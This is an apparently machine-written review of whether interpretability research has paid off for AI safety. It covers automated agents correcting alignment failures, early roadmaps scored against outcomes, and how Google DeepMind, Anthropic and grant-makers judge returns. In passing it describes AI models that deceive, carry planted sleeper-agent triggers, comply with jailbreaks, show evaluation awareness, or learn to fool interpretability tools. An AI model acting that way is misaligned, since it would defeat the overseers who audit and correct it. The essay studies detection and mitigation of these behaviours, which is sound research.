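Developers may choose a method because they know the people who invented it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the choice to AI agents. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct one of ten problems in a small open model, such as sycophancy, deception or compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could use almost any training method but could not copy answers from a stronger model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU.

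For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

Each method's score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who could not revise their ideas after testing them.

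Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 24% used activation steering. Its role varied a lot between problems. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the refusal direction, which was discovered through interpretability research. For power-seeking, 95% of their methods trained the model to prefer some answers over others. The winning method for sycophancy used the model's internals to steer a copy of it away from flattery, then trained the original to imitate the copy.

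Chen and colleagues tested which methods mattered for sycophancy by restricting what the agents could use. Agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning, with any data they could make, closed 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. Steering probably explains much of the last 7.7 points, but the restricted agents also lacked other methods, such as preference training, and each setup was run only once. The comparison also left out the unseen benchmark, so the extra gain may not carry over to new situations.

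The winning method for deception trained the model on its own honest answers, without editing any activations, but its written plan still used an interpretability finding. The agent adjusted only the attention layers to avoid changing the model's knowledge, because Geva and colleagues had traced factual recall to the MLP layers. The agents had to finalise these plans before they saw any results, so the plans are close to the kind of record that could prove a finding changed a decision.

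There are two reasons to doubt that the finding by Geva and colleagues changed the agent's plan. The rules required every plan to cite at least five works, which gave the agent a reason to find support for choices it would have made anyway. The best human proposal for deception also adjusted only the attention layers, without citing Geva and colleagues. That proposal did rely on evidence from the model's internals elsewhere. An earlier patching experiment had copied activations from a neutral prompt into a run where the user applied pressure, which raised the model's resistance from 49% to 86%. The human researcher took this as a sign that the model still had the right belief, so they trained it to answer consistently instead of teaching it new facts.

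In the test closest to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could create training data but could not propose new training methods, so it had no way to use the model's internals. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for data alone, though Sonnet had been optimising for the same audit. White-box methods may therefore offer little further improvement on problems that developers can already measure.

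Chen and colleagues could estimate the counterfactual value of internals fairly directly by repeating the main experiment and forbidding only white-box methods. They would need several runs for each problem and should compare results on the unseen benchmarks. The 24% figure partly reflects what the agents read. Before starting, the agents received a literature survey, prepared by other agents, that included activation steering, and their methods tended to follow whatever approach dominated the papers on each problem.

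### Missing records

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who chose to publish it. A company that tries several white-box methods and keeps one has more reason to describe that one than the methods it dropped. Kramár and colleagues are unusually open about where their probes fail, but they were still reporting a deployment that went ahead.

Successes also stay hidden for other reasons. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering", so researchers who apply a method inside a company gain little by writing it up. Companies also keep their training recipes secret, partly to protect them from competitors. *Conditional misalignment* describes what production training commonly includes, but outsiders cannot check that description against the recipes.

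A developer's silence about a method is weak evidence that the developer does not use it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company uses preventative steering, and a 50% chance that it would say so if it did. If the company says nothing, the chance that it uses the method falls to about 18% (0.15 ÷ 0.85). If it would disclose its use only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%.

Developers could fix much of this without publishing the details of their training methods. For each released model, they could list the white-box methods they tried in training and monitoring, which ones they kept, and which simpler methods they compared them with. Even if the list left out data and settings, readers could learn from it how often a method fails, which they can't learn from published successes.

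## Early roadmaps checked against outcomes

Many researchers have said publicly what they expect from interpretability, and some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) described how Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three claims about how neural networks work. In 2022, Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* set out eight levels of progress, and Neel Nanda listed 20 ways interpretability might help. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie took a sceptical view in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). In April 2025, Amodei announced a target for 2027 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

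The confidence column in the table estimates how likely another scorer with the same evidence would be to agree.

| Source | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah's views, 2019 | Tools should "reliably catch any problematic behavior" | Not achieved | High |
| Olah's views, 2019 | Understanding could replace trial and error in model design | Mostly not achieved | Medium |
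| Olah's views, 2019 | Stronger models get easier to interpret, up to about human level | Unresolved | Low |
| Olah's views, 2019 | Impressive results should be fairly easy to get within a few years | Correct | High |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" | Partly supported | Medium |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | Circuits can be "rigorously studied and understood" | Correct for some small circuits | High |
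| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" | Unresolved, with better evidence for features | Medium |
| Hubinger, 2022 | Tools that work on deceptive models are "extremely difficult" to build | Correct so far | High |
| Nanda's list, 2022 | "Better prediction of future systems" | Not achieved for large models | Medium |
| Nanda's list, 2022 | "Auditing for deception" | Partly achieved | Medium |
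| Segerie, 2023 | Whatever the aim, it is "probably better to do it without" interpretability | Mostly correct where researchers have tested it | Medium |
| Amodei, 2025 | Interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 | Not yet due | None |

Adding up the table's rows would be misleading. Olah's hope for auditing, Nanda's hope for detecting deception and Amodei's target are versions of one idea, so a single failure would count against supporters three times. Hindsight also affects which claims get scored. People remember these documents because they were influential or because later events made them interesting, and forgotten roadmaps may have done better or worse. Similarly, the two entries from Nanda's list are the ones Segerie picked out to criticise, so they may not represent the other 18. A fairer test would select every roadmap published in a given year before anyone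 looked at the results.

### Olah's hopes in 2019

Olah thought the most important use of interpretability was auditing. Developers would examine a model before release and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. His team at OpenAI was measuring its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

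Researchers have since won such games with language models, but under easier rules. In the 2025 game with a planted goal, the successful teams could search the training data, and in AuditBench the investigator could question the model. Olah wanted tools that would find problems without a lucky guess. He did not expect them to work on a model that was actively trying to deceive them, but nobody has demonstrated such tools even for models that are not.

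His second hope was deliberate design, in which engineers understand why a model works and use that understanding to improve it. He compared existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood, which might not teach a builder what to worry about in a bigger bridge. H3 and the registers in vision transformers came partly from this kind of understanding, but Alibaba's researchers still chose the position of their attention gate by comparing many alternatives. Companies publish little about how they choose designs, so confidence is only medium.

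Olah also hoped that developers would use interpretability tools to give a model feedback on its reasoning during training, though he warned that the model might learn to fool the tools. Researchers have developed several training methods that act on a model's internals, but there is little public evidence that developers use them. His last idea was "microscope AI", a model that takes no actions and is useful because people can extract what it has learned. Researchers have done this kind of extraction on a small scale, by finding chess concepts in a model and teaching them to human players. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI agents, and they have not.

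His most unusual forecast was about scale. He expected very simple models to be easy to interpret, and somewhat larger ones to be confusing because they lack the capacity to represent concepts properly. Stronger models would have clearer concepts up to about human level, after which the concepts would become alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.

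Later experience is discouraging but does not settle whether Olah's forecast was right. Google DeepMind's team reports that most techniques work poorly on large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Barez and colleagues add that training one kind of interpretable replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. But Olah's forecast was about how clear the concepts are, and researchers have no agreed scale for that. The concepts could be getting clearer even as the models become harder to study and require more compute.

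Olah was right that the field had plenty of discoveries within reach. He thought this would attract researchers, especially those who could not afford to train large models, and the field has since grown quickly. Hubinger stressed that his post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, so Olah may not deserve all the credit or blame.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong.

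A forum post praised the claims in *Zoom In* as "specific, concrete, testable". They are more specific than those in most roadmaps, but a scorer still has to decide what makes a unit fundamental and how similar two circuits must be to count as analogous.

The first claim was that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations. The refusal direction and Othello-GPT's representation of the board support the part about directions. The part about basic units is less certain. Barez and colleagues warn that many features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be illusory or have no effect on the model's behaviour, and that some of a model's computations may have no accurate description in human language.

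Olah and colleagues already knew that single neurons were often poor units of analysis. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the connection between them has 25 possible interpretations. They hoped either to "unfold" such neurons into pure features or to train networks without them. Researchers have tried both. SAEs do something like unfolding, but they reconstruct the network's activations with substantial error. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to replace frontier models.

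The second claim, that people can understand circuits, has the best support. In InceptionV1, researchers found neurons that detect curves and worked out from the weights how they do it. They then built a curve detector by setting all its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Later work explained circuits for modular addition and for completing a sentence with the right name.

*Zoom In* also suggested that researchers might eventually break down statements about a whole model's behaviour into statements about circuits. Researchers have not done this. Barez and colleagues report that most circuit-finding methods explain how a model produces one particular token, while complex behaviour usually develops over many tokens.

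The third claim, universality, matters most to alignment researchers because it affects whether facts about today's models will apply to later ones. *Zoom In* suggested that researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if universality were true in the strongest sense, but that if it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models and hope those models stopped changing every year.

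The original evidence for universality was anecdotal, mainly that curve detectors and a few other simple features appeared in several image models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites later studies that found similar representations in networks with different starting points, sizes, architectures and tasks. But networks with similar representations can still use them differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks seemed to do. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that example, arguing that the networks share a common geometry under certain conditions, so universality may still hold. Part of the disagreement is over what universality means. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that the term can refer to features, circuits or algorithms, and that researchers rarely say which they mean.

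Even within one model, the circuit that researchers find can depend on the inputs they use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested the connections shared by circuits from five different input conditions. On their own, these connections recovered 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 13.7% in the largest. The shared core is still real, because it did at least 200 times better than random sets of connections of the same size.

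### Hubinger's levels and Nanda's list

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger's levels of transparency range from roughly a partial understanding of some trained model to a comprehensive understanding of a deceptive model, using tools that keep working when developers train the model against them. He also distinguishes between inspecting a finished model, rewarding a model for being transparent during training, and designing it to be transparent from the start.

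The roadmap is hard to score because it puts the levels in order but gives no dates, so there is no schedule for the field to fall behind. In 2023 Segerie judged that the field had reached level 2 and had already encountered negative results at level 4. He noted that only levels 7 and 8 would provide a way to combat deception. Those levels still look distant. Probes can detect when a sleeper agent's trigger is active, but the researchers who showed this had planted the trigger and knew what it was. Hubinger was right that dealing with deceptive models would be extremely difficult, though few people would have expected otherwise.

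Nanda's list was also cautious. One entry suggested that interpretability may reveal principles that let researchers extrapolate from current systems to future ones, as scaling laws do. His example was the discovery that models can rapidly gain abilities when induction heads form. Segerie objected that researchers had found the rapid gain by measuring the model's error and its ability to copy random text, and that interpretability had only identified the heads that appeared at the same time. No one has since publicly used a model's internals to forecast when a large model would gain an important ability, though someone may have done so privately.

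Another entry suggested that researchers might detect deception without fully auditing a model, perhaps by looking at random parts of it. This has partly come true. Researchers have examined the internals of real models to investigate deceptive behaviour and evaluation awareness, but they usually knew what they were looking for. Examining random parts of a model has not become a working method for finding deception.

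### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately bet that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". The goal and the bet need separate scores because someone can set an ambitious goal without expecting to meet it, and missing the 2027 target would not refute a forecast for 2030–2035.

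The date is ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, and the other terms are even less clear. Suppose that users and testers find 20 serious problems in a model during its first year, and that Anthropic's internal methods had flagged 15 of them before release. The methods would have caught most of the problems, but if they had also raised 400 false alarms, fewer than 4% of their warnings would have been correct, and nobody would call them reliable. The target also does not require that ordinary tests would have missed the problems, so Anthropic could meet it with methods that add little to ordinary testing.

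Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. Those might still be enough to detect most problems if they included the right ones, but nobody knows how to check whether they do.

The results from AuditBench and CHIVE give little reason to expect success in 2027, though Anthropic may have better tools than it has published. To avoid an argument about the result, the company could say now which problems count, how many false alarms it would accept and who will judge.

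### The sceptics' record

Segerie wrote that, to start a discussion, he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong. *Zoom In* contained a similar warning, so it is fairest to score both on what they claimed while keeping the caveats in mind.

His main claim, that people can probably do better without interpretability, has held up well in careful comparisons such as AxBench and AuditBench. The clearest exception is monitoring for misuse with probes that need little compute. Evaluation awareness may be another, but nobody has made the comparison.

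Whether these exceptions count depends on how one defines interpretability. Segerie was unsure in 2023 whether steering vectors qualified, and Google DeepMind's team says the Sonnet 4.5 work was not mechanistic interpretability because its main result was an application. Excluding probes and steering makes the sceptics' claim much easier to defend. Supporters who include them can point to real uses, but have less evidence that understanding models was what helped. Each side should use a single definition to count both successes and failures.

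Segerie complained that researchers explain phenomena such as grokking only after someone has observed them, and he also asked for counterexamples. Varma and colleagues provided a good but limited one that same year when they predicted ungrokking.

Segerie also made a safer forecast. He thought that if Google DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would much more likely have used regular prompting than interpretability alone. Developers have noticed most known misbehaviour in models' outputs, which fits his forecast. But the word "alone" makes the forecast easy to meet, since almost any investigator would also talk to the model. Judged by the same standard as supporters' predictions, it deserves little credit.

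Despite the pessimism in his essay, Segerie called it promising to look for a model's goal and redirect it. He also recommended more work on latent adversarial training, which as far as he knew nobody had tested in the form proposed. Casper and colleagues later tested a version of it.

Stephen Casper, who led that work, used a better format for his own doubts about interpretability. He numbered his predictions about Anthropic's SAE research and graded them in 2024. Numbering prevents a forecaster from later choosing which remarks count as predictions. An independent judge would improve the format further, since forecasters may grade themselves generously.

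### How supporters revised their views

In 2025 Nanda said he had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one, but had since rejected both beliefs. He argued that people were right to distrust a model's outputs but had not been as demanding of interpretability, which also has serious problems. Superposition makes a model's internals hard to read, and the best tools introduce errors. He also doubted that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

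Nanda still saw value in interpretability research. Internal methods may fail in different ways from behavioural tests, so using both makes it harder for a model to hide. But he said interpretability would probably not be his first choice for early transformative AI, and he suggested monitoring the chain of thought as an easier option. He was less sure about the longer term, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

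Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published its own list of the field's successes and failures. The successes included the discovery of unexpected phenomena, such as planning and basic introspection, and AI agents that carry out investigations. The team also credited researchers with learning to interpret what a model picked up during fine-tuning and with adding insight into the causes of deception and blackmail. It attributed these successes to a very incomplete but useful understanding of models.

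The failures were mostly in the older effort to reverse-engineer a whole network. Features can be spread across several layers, and models increasingly work through long interactions with tools. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. The team wrote that it was disappointed by the progress of this ambitious work, including its own, but did not rule out success with more time and investment.

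These revisions are to the researchers' credit, but they make the record harder to score. For example, the Google DeepMind team took up SAEs because they might provide an interpretable account of any activation, and later valued them mainly for discovering things nobody was looking for. If an auditor applies only the new goal, the project looks like a success from the start. The auditor should instead keep the original score and begin a new entry on the day the goal changed. The hope for a general account of activations then remains unfulfilled, and SAEs get credit for discovery only for what they found under the new goal.

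Many supporters of interpretability have made a similar change on a larger scale. They used to justify the research as a way to certify models, and now they justify it as a way to learn how models work. The scientific justification may be right, but researchers who adopted it after certification proved difficult cannot cite the old roadmaps as predictions of scientific success. They need new roadmaps that set dates and state what would count as failure.

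### Does understanding models make them safer?

In 2026, Barez and colleagues addressed this question for mechanistic interpretability. They credit the field with extracting features, finding circuits, changing specific behaviours and shaping how researchers think about a model's computations. But they conclude that its usefulness for safety "remains debated" and that nobody has properly tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. They recommend using mechanistic interpretability as one of several defences, because it cannot guarantee safety on its own.

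The survey still describes mechanistic methods as necessary for explaining how a behaviour arises, identifying intentions that a model hides from its outputs, verifying that a model lacks some ability, and guaranteeing its behaviour on inputs unlike those tested. These methods can still be inadequate, because researchers often study a simpler replacement for the original model. Barez and colleagues point out that the original could contain a deception circuit even if the replacement has none. Their argument about guarantees therefore mostly explains why black-box methods do not provide them, and current white-box methods do not provide them either.

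They also ask whether developers would need interpretability if they had another way to make models safe. Better training might eventually prevent the failures that now require researchers to look inside models. The survey reports no consensus on this, but predicts that mechanistic analysis will remain "indispensable" in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. That seems too strong, because the same survey reports that current mechanistic tools do not clearly help AI investigators. Such tools could still become indispensable for some kinds of failure, plausibly including evaluation awareness.

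The survey's most important criticism for alignment science may be that researchers generally treat interpretability and alignment as separate problems. Developers who understand how a model refuses a request can check or change its refusals, but they cannot learn from this what the model should value or whether its good behaviour reflects what people intended.

The survey's criticism is milder than Segerie's, because an untested assumption may still be true. It is also hard to dismiss, because the survey's contributors include people who developed the field's methods, such as Mor Geva. They name better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems.

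## How funders and AI developers judge the returns

Funders and AI companies must decide how much to spend on interpretability before anyone has settled whether it makes models safer. Their decisions are some evidence of its value, because a company can see unpublished results, knows what else its researchers could be doing, and loses money if it chooses badly.

Funding decisions are weak evidence that interpretability research has paid off scientifically. A budget reflects hopes for the future as much as past results, and a company may fund interpretability to attract researchers, reassure the public or develop a product. Funders and developers also influence one another. For example, Olah was already a co-founder of Anthropic when he wrote the grant criteria for Open Philanthropy, a large funder, in *Interpretability* (2021). If both organisations then fund similar research, their judgements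 of its value are far from independent.

A decision to stop interpretability work is usually stronger evidence of whether the work is useful than a decision to continue. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would keep funding its interpretability team 90% of the time if the work were useful and 70% of the time if it were not. Learning that the funding continued would multiply the odds that the work is useful by only about 1.3 (0.9 ÷ 0.7). If a team would abandon its own speciality 10% of the time if it were useful and 50% of the time if it were not, learning that the team had done so would divide the odds by five.

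### Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders

*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) says that the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in April 2024 were to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs. By August the team had released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of more than 2,000 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

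The SAEs in this collection give each feature its own threshold, *θ*, which they learn in training. If a feature's strength *z* on some input is above *θ*, the SAE keeps it, and otherwise sets it to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compares this design with two others on two measures. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once. Fidelity is how little the language model suffers when researchers replace its real activations with the SAE's reconstruction:

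loss increase = model's loss with the reconstruction − model's ordinary loss

A design counts as better if it increases the loss less with the same number of active features. The new design did as well as the others or better.

Suppose an improved SAE cuts the loss increase from 0.10 to 0.08. Researchers still don't know whether its features match the model's concepts, because they have no independent list of those concepts to check against. They also don't know whether the information the SAE still loses is the part they need. Google DeepMind later concluded that in the six months after Anthropic's influential SAE paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from a separate study, also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people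 care about.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then looked for an objectively measurable task that mattered to people outside interpretability and might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as synonyms for its key words. A classifier that relied on alarming words would get these wrong.

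The team expected sparse SAE probes to generalise better than ordinary linear probes in this test. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did significantly worse on unfamiliar data when the team trained them on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations. The SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent, which the team could not have learned from the loss increase.

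The SAEs' one success was exposing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The researchers removed these differences, and doing so may also have helped the linear probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. However, Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the differences without SAEs, given more time. If so, the delay *T* for this discovery was short.

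The team wrote that the probe results alone would not have changed its direction. Other work, including AxBench, had also reported disappointing results on probing, unlearning and steering. Any one group might have picked an unsuitable task, but if SAEs were a great advance, researchers should have had little trouble finding tasks where SAEs beat simpler methods. The large investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, and the team no longer expected that. In 2025 it gave basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other subjects, including comparisons between models, model organisms of deception and models that reason at length.

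This spending decision is unusually well documented, because the team reported what it expected, what it found and what it did next. Its main test relied on thousands of labelled examples, however, and anyone who has those already knows what to look for. SAEs are most useful to people who don't. They also had partial success in classifying personal information, where they seemed to do better than the alternatives overall but worse on English text. The decision is therefore good evidence that the field was spending too much on SAEs, but much weaker evidence that they are useless. The team agreed, kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research. A second Gemma Scope was announced in December 2025.

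The team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. Outsiders cannot check this, but the published results are enough to explain the change.

### Anthropic's case for investing

In April 2025 Amodei announced that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability. He compared testing a model for deception from outside to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He also thought recent work on circuits had brought the field close to a breakthrough.

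Amodei's argument depends heavily on timing. He bet that an "MRI for AI" was five to ten years away, but thought very advanced AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable diagnosis would come too late for the first very advanced systems. He suggested that limits on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability work. Even with that extra time, diagnosis would come too late unless interpretability advanced faster than he bet or powerful AI arrived later than he feared. Amodei replies that each advance still helps by making models somewhat easier to diagnose. This is a reasonable case for spending more, but it depends on the value of partial tools, which he illustrated mainly with one auditing game.

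Amodei expects part of the return to be commercial. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage in industries where customers value explanations, and advised competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. Mortgage lending is one such industry, because the law can require lenders to explain their decisions. Spending on interpretability could therefore be good business for Anthropic even if alignment researchers learned nothing from it.

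Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups. Venture investment in such companies, including Goodfire, is mainly a bet that customers will pay for the tools. A lender might pay for any explanation that satisfies a regulator, and saliency maps showed that a worthless explanation can look convincing. Sales could fund tools that alignment researchers also use, but investment isn't evidence that this has happened.

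Anthropic now says its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. It also says techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. One such technique, the natural-language autoencoder, did not improve predictions about everyday behaviour in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, though Anthropic may have better evidence from its own audits.

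Anthropic also publishes some of its safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. *Previous goals* records those it has met or changed. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for testing its own safeguards, due in January 2027, and marked it complete in October 2026. Anthropic could record Amodei's aim for 2027 in the same way.

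Google DeepMind and Anthropic disagree less than their announcements suggest. Google DeepMind cut back one line of research but kept its interpretability team, while Anthropic promised to spend more on the field as a whole. The Anthropic group that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only five people, and its best method was a simple steering vector. Interpretability spending could be worthwhile at both companies even if most of the money spent on SAEs was not.

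### What grant-makers ask for

Philanthropic funders publish their criteria, so outsiders can see how their standards have changed. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for interpretability proposals in 2021 and 2025, and Schmidt Sciences opened a pilot programme in 2026.

| Call | What it sought from interpretability | Money on offer | Comparison with simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|
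| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Progress towards reverse engineering whole networks | Up to $1 million per proposal, for up to two years | Not among the criteria |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Mainly practical uses of white-box methods | $40 million planned across 21 areas of safety research | Required for practical uses and for monitoring with probes |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Ways to detect and reduce deception | $300,000 to $1 million per project, for one to three years | Tools should beat methods that don't use the weights |

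In 2021 Olah preferred a rigorous understanding of a small part of a model to a looser understanding of the whole. He wanted methods that could, with enough human effort, eventually explain everything in a network. He proposed several ways to tell whether researchers had succeeded: they might be able to say what every neuron does and check each claim against the previous layer, explain every weight, or write a working copy of the network by hand without consulting the original. He estimated that researchers had explained about 30% of the neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, which was by far the closest anyone had come to explaining a whole network.

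These are demanding tests of whether an explanation is true, but researchers could pass all of them without changing any decision outside the field. Olah did give safety reasons for the work, including his hope that it would reveal problems nobody had thought to test for, as when an analysis of an image model found neurons related to religion, pregnancy and mental health. But applicants did not have to show that their methods found such problems better than other methods. That was a defensible way to fund a young field, for the reasons Ngo gives, though it left the funder with little basis for judging payoff later.

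The standard had changed by 2025, when Open Philanthropy wrote that interpretability had found few practical uses and had rarely outperformed black-box methods. It made practical uses of white-box methods one of its favourite topics, and required applicants to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods. It also recognised that combining them might work better than using either alone, and that a probe that performs worse than a baseline can still be useful alongside it. In work on new ways to find features, it wanted alternatives to SAEs and preferred substantial changes over small improvements on existing metrics.

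The funder and Google DeepMind's team became more cautious about SAEs at about the same time. They drew on many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

Open Philanthropy still offered money for basic research on reverse engineering small networks, partly because the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues had led to a lot of further work. That further work was within interpretability, so it is weaker evidence of payoff than the funder demanded from practical projects. A funder can reasonably use different standards for basic and applied research, but then it needs some other way to decide when basic research has failed.

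Schmidt Sciences set a narrower goal of detecting or steering deception. It will not fund new training objectives for SAEs unless the researchers also measure their effect on that goal. It welcomes negative results that show where ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability-based steering. These rules should produce useful comparisons, but they exclude much of alignment science, such as work on forecasting how models generalise, unless researchers connect it to deception. Schmidt Sciences' broader *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) covers understanding and predicting the risks of frontier AI, with some grants of $5 million or more.

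The pilot could lead to a much larger investment if it shows "signs of meaningful progress", which the call does not define. If Schmidt Sciences defined them before seeing any results, for example as a minimum improvement over the best black-box detector on new kinds of deception, its decision about the larger programme would be unusually good evidence that the research pays off or doesn't. Otherwise, a decision to expand could simply mean that the grantees had produced interesting papers.

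### Money and staff

The available figures cover parts of the field and do not add up to a total. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) put the awards from the 2021 call at $14,459,002, a figure updated to $15,700,072 in March 2024. This covers every research direction in the call. The page lists 23 recipients, five of them for interpretability, but not the amount each received. Interpretability received about $3.4 million if all 23 got equal shares, and no more than $5 million if the original limit of $1 million applied to each of the five.

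The $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend in 2025 is also a poor guide to spending on interpretability. Seven of the 21 research areas were about making models more transparent, but the funder marked only one of them as a favourite, compared with four of the five areas on adversarial testing and training. It said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if it received enough good applications.

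Estimates of staff are just as rough. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on practical, safety-focused interpretability. Its list of associated people cannot be used as a headcount because it includes Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers, who probably do not work on it full time. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said mechanistic interpretability had recently grown to "a couple of hundred people".

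If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, which is only an assumption, 30 to 60 researchers cost $9–18 million a year and 200 cost $60 million. Computing power would add to this, and salaries at AI companies may be much higher. The public grants are probably only a modest part of the total, and the companies that pay for much of the rest publish far less about how they judge that spending.

According to a summary of the same interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. This is a claim about marginal value, and he still thinks the field needs people. His hopes for it have shifted from a low chance of an enormous success to a high chance of a moderate one. This shift need not change the expected value, since a 5% chance of 100 units is worth the same as a 50% chance of 10. But it should change how a funder judges results,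 because years without success, which were to be expected under the old hope, would now be a bad sign.

### Evaluating past grants

Open Philanthropy's page on the 2021 round lists the recipients and the total but not what the research achieved. Schmidt Sciences will ask for interim and final reports and meet with grantees to understand the impact of its funding, but it describes the meetings as "not evaluative". This may encourage researchers to be honest about failures, but someone else would have to judge whether the programme succeeded.

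A proper evaluation would start with predictions. Applicants to the 2025 call first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. A funder could ask them to include in it the result they expect, how likely they think it is, and which decision outside interpretability it would change. For older grants, evaluators could give the original proposals to people who have not seen the results and ask them to write down what each project would have had to find to count as a success.

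The evaluators would then need a comparison group of behavioural research. The 2021 round also paid for work on truthful AI, human feedback and the measurement of risk, so they could compare the interpretability projects with others that the same funder chose at about the same time. This would help to show whether interpretability was the better choice of field, but not what the grants themselves added, because a well-known professor might have found the money elsewhere. To estimate that, evaluators could check how many proposals that narrowly missed funding went ahead anyway.

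Finally, the evaluators would count the decisions that the research changed. They would ask each grantee to name people who had used the research, interview those people as in a good citation study, and give more weight to important decisions.

Five interpretability grants are too few to judge returns by counting how many changed a decision. If each has a 10% chance of changing one, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them will, so a funder would learn very little from a count of zero. With 50 grants, the chance of a zero falls to about 0.5%. Funders would therefore have to pool their records, including those of failed projects, and have the grants scored by people who had no part in choosing them.
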